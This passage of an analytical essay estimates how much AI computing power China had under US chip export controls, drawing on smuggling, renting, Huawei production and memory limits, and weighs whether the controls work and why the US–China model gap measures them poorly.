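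558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The two men compared results only after finishing, but the match is probably a coincidence. Changing the 20% to 10% or 30% changes the result to 5.6 million or 1.9 million, respectively. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, since his 558,000 already includes idle chips. Applying the 20% only to chips in use (about 271,000, with training averaged over the year) gives 1.4 million.

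An official Chinese figure provides a better check on the estimate of computing power inside China. According to a government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed to, China had 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) of AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, so if the speech used 16-bit speeds, this is about 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria's first three rows add up to 1.8 million.

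### China beside American companies

The five largest US owners of AI chips (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. This implies a world total of about 20 million, higher than the 15 million Epoch AI had published in January.

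Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases this category on chips sold to companies based in China. It excludes smuggled chips and counts rented chips under the cloud companies that own them. Including both, as ChinaTalk does, raises the Chinese share to about a seventh. By that count, all of China's AI companies, universities and government agencies together have a little over half as much computing power as Google. The chips inside China amount to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

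China's computing power is also spread over more sites and owners, which is a handicap mainly for training AI models. According to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

### What Chinese companies would have bought

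To measure the effect of the controls, Chinese compute should be compared with what Chinese companies would have bought if BIS had never restricted the chips. The gap between American and Chinese compute doesn't measure that effect, because American companies might have bought far more chips anyway. They have more money and started spending heavily earlier.

The controls reduced how much computing power Chinese buyers could get for their money. The $18 billion they spent on H20s would have bought about 600,000 H100s at $30,000 each, with nearly three times as much raw computing power as the H20s. This comparison uses money they actually spent, so it doesn't require a guess about their budgets.

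Any estimate of what China would have bought without the controls has to start from market shares, because Nvidia could sell nearly every advanced chip it could get made, and extra sales to China would mostly have meant fewer chips for other buyers. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, the last full one before the controls, customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue, which included gaming cards. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other restricted destinations had been supplying 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. In the fiscal year to January 2025, when Nvidia could offer China little better than the H20, China's share of total revenue was still 13%.

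Nvidia's chips made up a little over 60% of the world's AI compute in Epoch AI's January count, or about 12 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. Legal and smuggled Nvidia chips in China add up to about 900,000, based on ChinaTalk's figures.

| Assumed Chinese share of Nvidia's compute | Nvidia compute in China without controls | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.6 million | 0.7 million |
| 20% | 2.4 million | 1.5 million |
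| 25% | 3 million | 2.1 million |

By this rough estimate, the controls left Chinese companies with 40% to 70% less Nvidia compute than they would otherwise have owned. Renting made up for much of the shortfall. The companies rented about a million H100-equivalents, which is more than the shortfall in the first row and about half of the shortfall in the last. However, they would have rented some chips abroad anyway to serve customers there.

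Spending plans support the lower rows, because Chinese companies were unlikely to keep buying a quarter of Nvidia's output while their American rivals spent so much more. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $70 billion for Chinese internet companies' data centers, about a tenth as much.

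But the controls also hold those budgets down, since a company that can't get chips has less to spend money on. Tencent said in November 2025 that it would invest less that year than it had planned, because of the supply of AI chips. The strongest evidence is ByteDance, whose revenue overtook Meta's in early 2025. In late 2025 it was planning to invest about $23 billion the following year, according to the Financial Times, while Meta soon announced a plan for at least $115 billion. A fivefold gap is unusual for companies with similar sales. Some of it must come from ByteDance's habit of renting computing power, which doesn't count as investment, and from Meta's unusual willingness to spend, but the controls very likely account for some of it too.

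Orders for the H200 also suggest that Chinese companies were short of chips. Introl's *The H200 Paradox* reports that they had about $14 billion of orders pending in early 2026. At $30,000 each, that is around 470,000 chips, more than all the lawful imports in ChinaTalk's count. American buyers were already replacing the H200 at the time.

Beijing's own restrictions complicate any such estimate. Chinese authorities told state-funded data centers that were less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips they had already installed, according to a Reuters report relayed in PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. They also kept out most of the licensed H200s. The estimate is therefore most reliable for the years up to mid-2025, when Chinese buyers were still buying almost every chip they could get. For those years, a share between 13% and 20% seems most plausible, which puts the loss of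 Nvidia compute inside China at about 0.7 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

### What developers say about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem, and that money never had been. Since then, several Chinese developers have had to turn customers away. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its programming interface in February 2025, when its servers couldn't keep up with demand after its sudden rise to fame. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 that the company couldn't install servers as fast as demand grew. In January 2026, Z.ai, a Beijing developer, cut daily sales of its coding subscription by 80% because it lacked computing power.

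Fast growth can cause such shortages anywhere, and American developers limit their customers too, but China seems to have much less compute left for research. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting delivery demands took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to the next generation. The available numbers fit his account. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute, or some 850,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training. Corvino's estimate for dedicated training chips in all of China is 128,000.

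DeepSeek has been central to the argument over how Chinese developers get their chips. The H800s it reported using for its V3 model were lawful, but SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that it had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, including many H20s and about 10,000 restricted H100s. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used H800s. In February 2026 another official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, which resembles The Information's earlier report of dismantled servers. No court has tested any of these allegations, and the officials did not publish their evidence.

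DeepSeek's experience with Chinese chips is better documented and less favorable to Huawei. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model, and the release slipped by months. By September 2026 DeepSeek reportedly planned to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Huawei rates these at about half the speed of an H100, so together they would equal about 80,000 H100s. Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek faces waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

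The remote access rule of November 2026 affected younger companies most. Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centers outside China and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model that summer. It has since dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported these details, as summarized in Parekh (2026), *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. Moonshot and its rival MiniMax may now have to rent from Alibaba or Tencent, which compete with them. The rule also affected the larger companies. Tencent warned about its next models, and Wu said Alibaba might scale back its long-term target for data centers.

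Developers have reasons to slant what they say about their computing power. They can blame a late model on a chip shortage. Corvino argues that Chinese labs also tend to understate the compute they use, because it makes them look efficient and draws less attention from export control officials. The surge in gray-market prices during 2026 is better evidence of a shortage than developers' statements because it is harder to fake.

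### Chips made in China

Much of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted as Chinese probably came from Taiwan. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B chip and found a die made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from manufacturing for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered matching dies. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million such dies and that Huawei had them all.

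A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count needed

600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies.

Huawei's stockpile of dies could have supplied almost all of them. Some dies fail during packaging, and the Chinese foundry SMIC made others, but much of what looks like domestic substitution came from another leak in the controls. That leak was temporary, because Huawei can use each die only once.

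SMIC has to make up the difference without extreme ultraviolet machines, which TSMC uses to print its finest circuits. ASML is the only company that makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead prints the same layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst who says SMIC's factories are running at 98% of capacity, which leaves little room for new orders.

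Memory may be the tighter limit. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei relied on foreign stacks it had bought before BIS restricted them in December 2024. SemiAnalysis projected in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 910Cs, which would provide about as much computing power as 190,000 H100s.

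The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure. It expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. At 2.5 H100s per B300, this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, between 1% and 2% of American output. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei averaged about 350,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. Its output could therefore have stayed flat or fallen in 2026, as expected for a company running down its stocks of foreign dies and memory. DeepSeek's reported order alone would take at least a fifth of the year's production.

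Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and Kok and colleagues put Nvidia's share at 55%. These shares are a poor measure of computing power because they count a slow chip the same as a fast one. Epoch AI found that, measured by rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power during 2025, because Nvidia's lawful sales there were mostly slow chips and then nearly stopped.

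Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Chinese chipmakers could reach that share without making more chips if Nvidia's sales disappeared. Shares in Huawei's suppliers rose sharply after the November rule (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*), but investors were betting on demand, and Chinese chipmakers already had plenty of it.

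Hart reports that the Chinese government is targeting 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, backed by $532 billion of investment. If this again refers to 16-bit speeds, it would equal the computing power of about 10 million H100s, six times the official figure for 2025 and half the world's total that year.

### Do the controls work?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Feith, who makes a similar case, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Production figures support both arguments. Chinese factories can't replace what the controls keep out, and when Washington allowed H200 sales to China, the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that those sales could supply up to a million chips,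 four times the compute China could make for itself that year. Their argument is weaker on what the controls had achieved by 2026, because China was getting so much compute by other means.

*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* calls the American barriers on chips "porous", citing the Shenzhen market and rentals by Alibaba and ByteDance. Zakaria goes further, saying that renting made the controls on the chips in those foreign clusters "impotent". Of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents he counts, about 1.5 million are smuggled or rented, including most of the fast chips. Chinese companies also seem able to use distant clusters for large-scale training, although Zakaria suggests that signals take too long to reach them. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters, and Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance have all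 reportedly trained models this way.

The controls could still have had a large effect despite a leak of that size. Chinese companies probably had less Nvidia compute than they would have bought without the controls, and they paid more for the chips that were smuggled. Leland Miller of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Axios that nobody would smuggle on this scale without "enormous desperation" for chips in China. The smuggling cases can therefore be cited as evidence both that the rules were easy to break and that the buyers who broke them were short of chips.

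Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the third view, that tighter controls push China to become self-sufficient and make the United States lose its influence. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who also expect faster adoption of domestic chips. The controls have probably given Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, such as DeepSeek, which did not turn to Huawei's Ascend chips out of preference.

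Selling more American chips to China doesn't appear to slow its effort to make its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds that the decision to allow H200 sales has not altered that effort. Chinese factories are short of chipmaking machines and memory, and more orders would not supply either.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, offers a way to test how much the effect on rivals would have to matter. It projects how many times more compute the United States will have installed in 2030 than Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad:

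| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and supervised renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group's projections suggest that if Huang is entirely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as if Washington had kept selling and China had grown slowly. If the controls speed up Chinese production by less than that, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. In 2027, before new factories could make much difference, strict enforcement would double the lead from sixfold to twelvefold. These projections come from one consulting firm and stop in 2030. A self-sufficient Chinese industry could harm the United States more after that, when Huawei might be exporting chips in quantity.

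Strict enforcement in this scenario means stopping smuggling, stopping unlicensed renting, and withdrawing the H200 licenses. The United States had never tried all three at once before November 2026, so the results from 2022 to 2026 reflect much looser controls.

### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

Chinese AI models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Commentators often judge the controls by this gap, but it depends on much more than chips, so a gap this short doesn't by itself show that the controls are useless.

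Consider what compute alone would predict. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If model quality depended on nothing else, a developer with 1/*R* of OpenAI's compute would be behind by

12 × log *R* ÷ log 4 months.

A Chinese developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would trail it by about 20 months. A seven-month lag would imply a little less than half of OpenAI's compute, and no Chinese AI startup is known to have that much. Something besides chips is therefore closing the gap. Chinese labs have talented researchers, who publish many of their methods and learn from what others publish. They get more from each chip, as DeepSeek did by working around the H800's slow links.

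Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, which lets them benefit from someone else's computing. Parekh writes that OpenAI and Anthropic began to police it much more aggressively in September 2026. In October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the gap was three to six months and could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. They made that estimate before the remote access rule, so it concerns only distillation, not chips.

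The effects of the export controls are now hard to separate from those of American labs' safeguards against distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay to both the loss of overseas data centers and the safeguards. CNBC reported in late November that the same combination could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. A wider gap would not show how much the export controls contributed to it.
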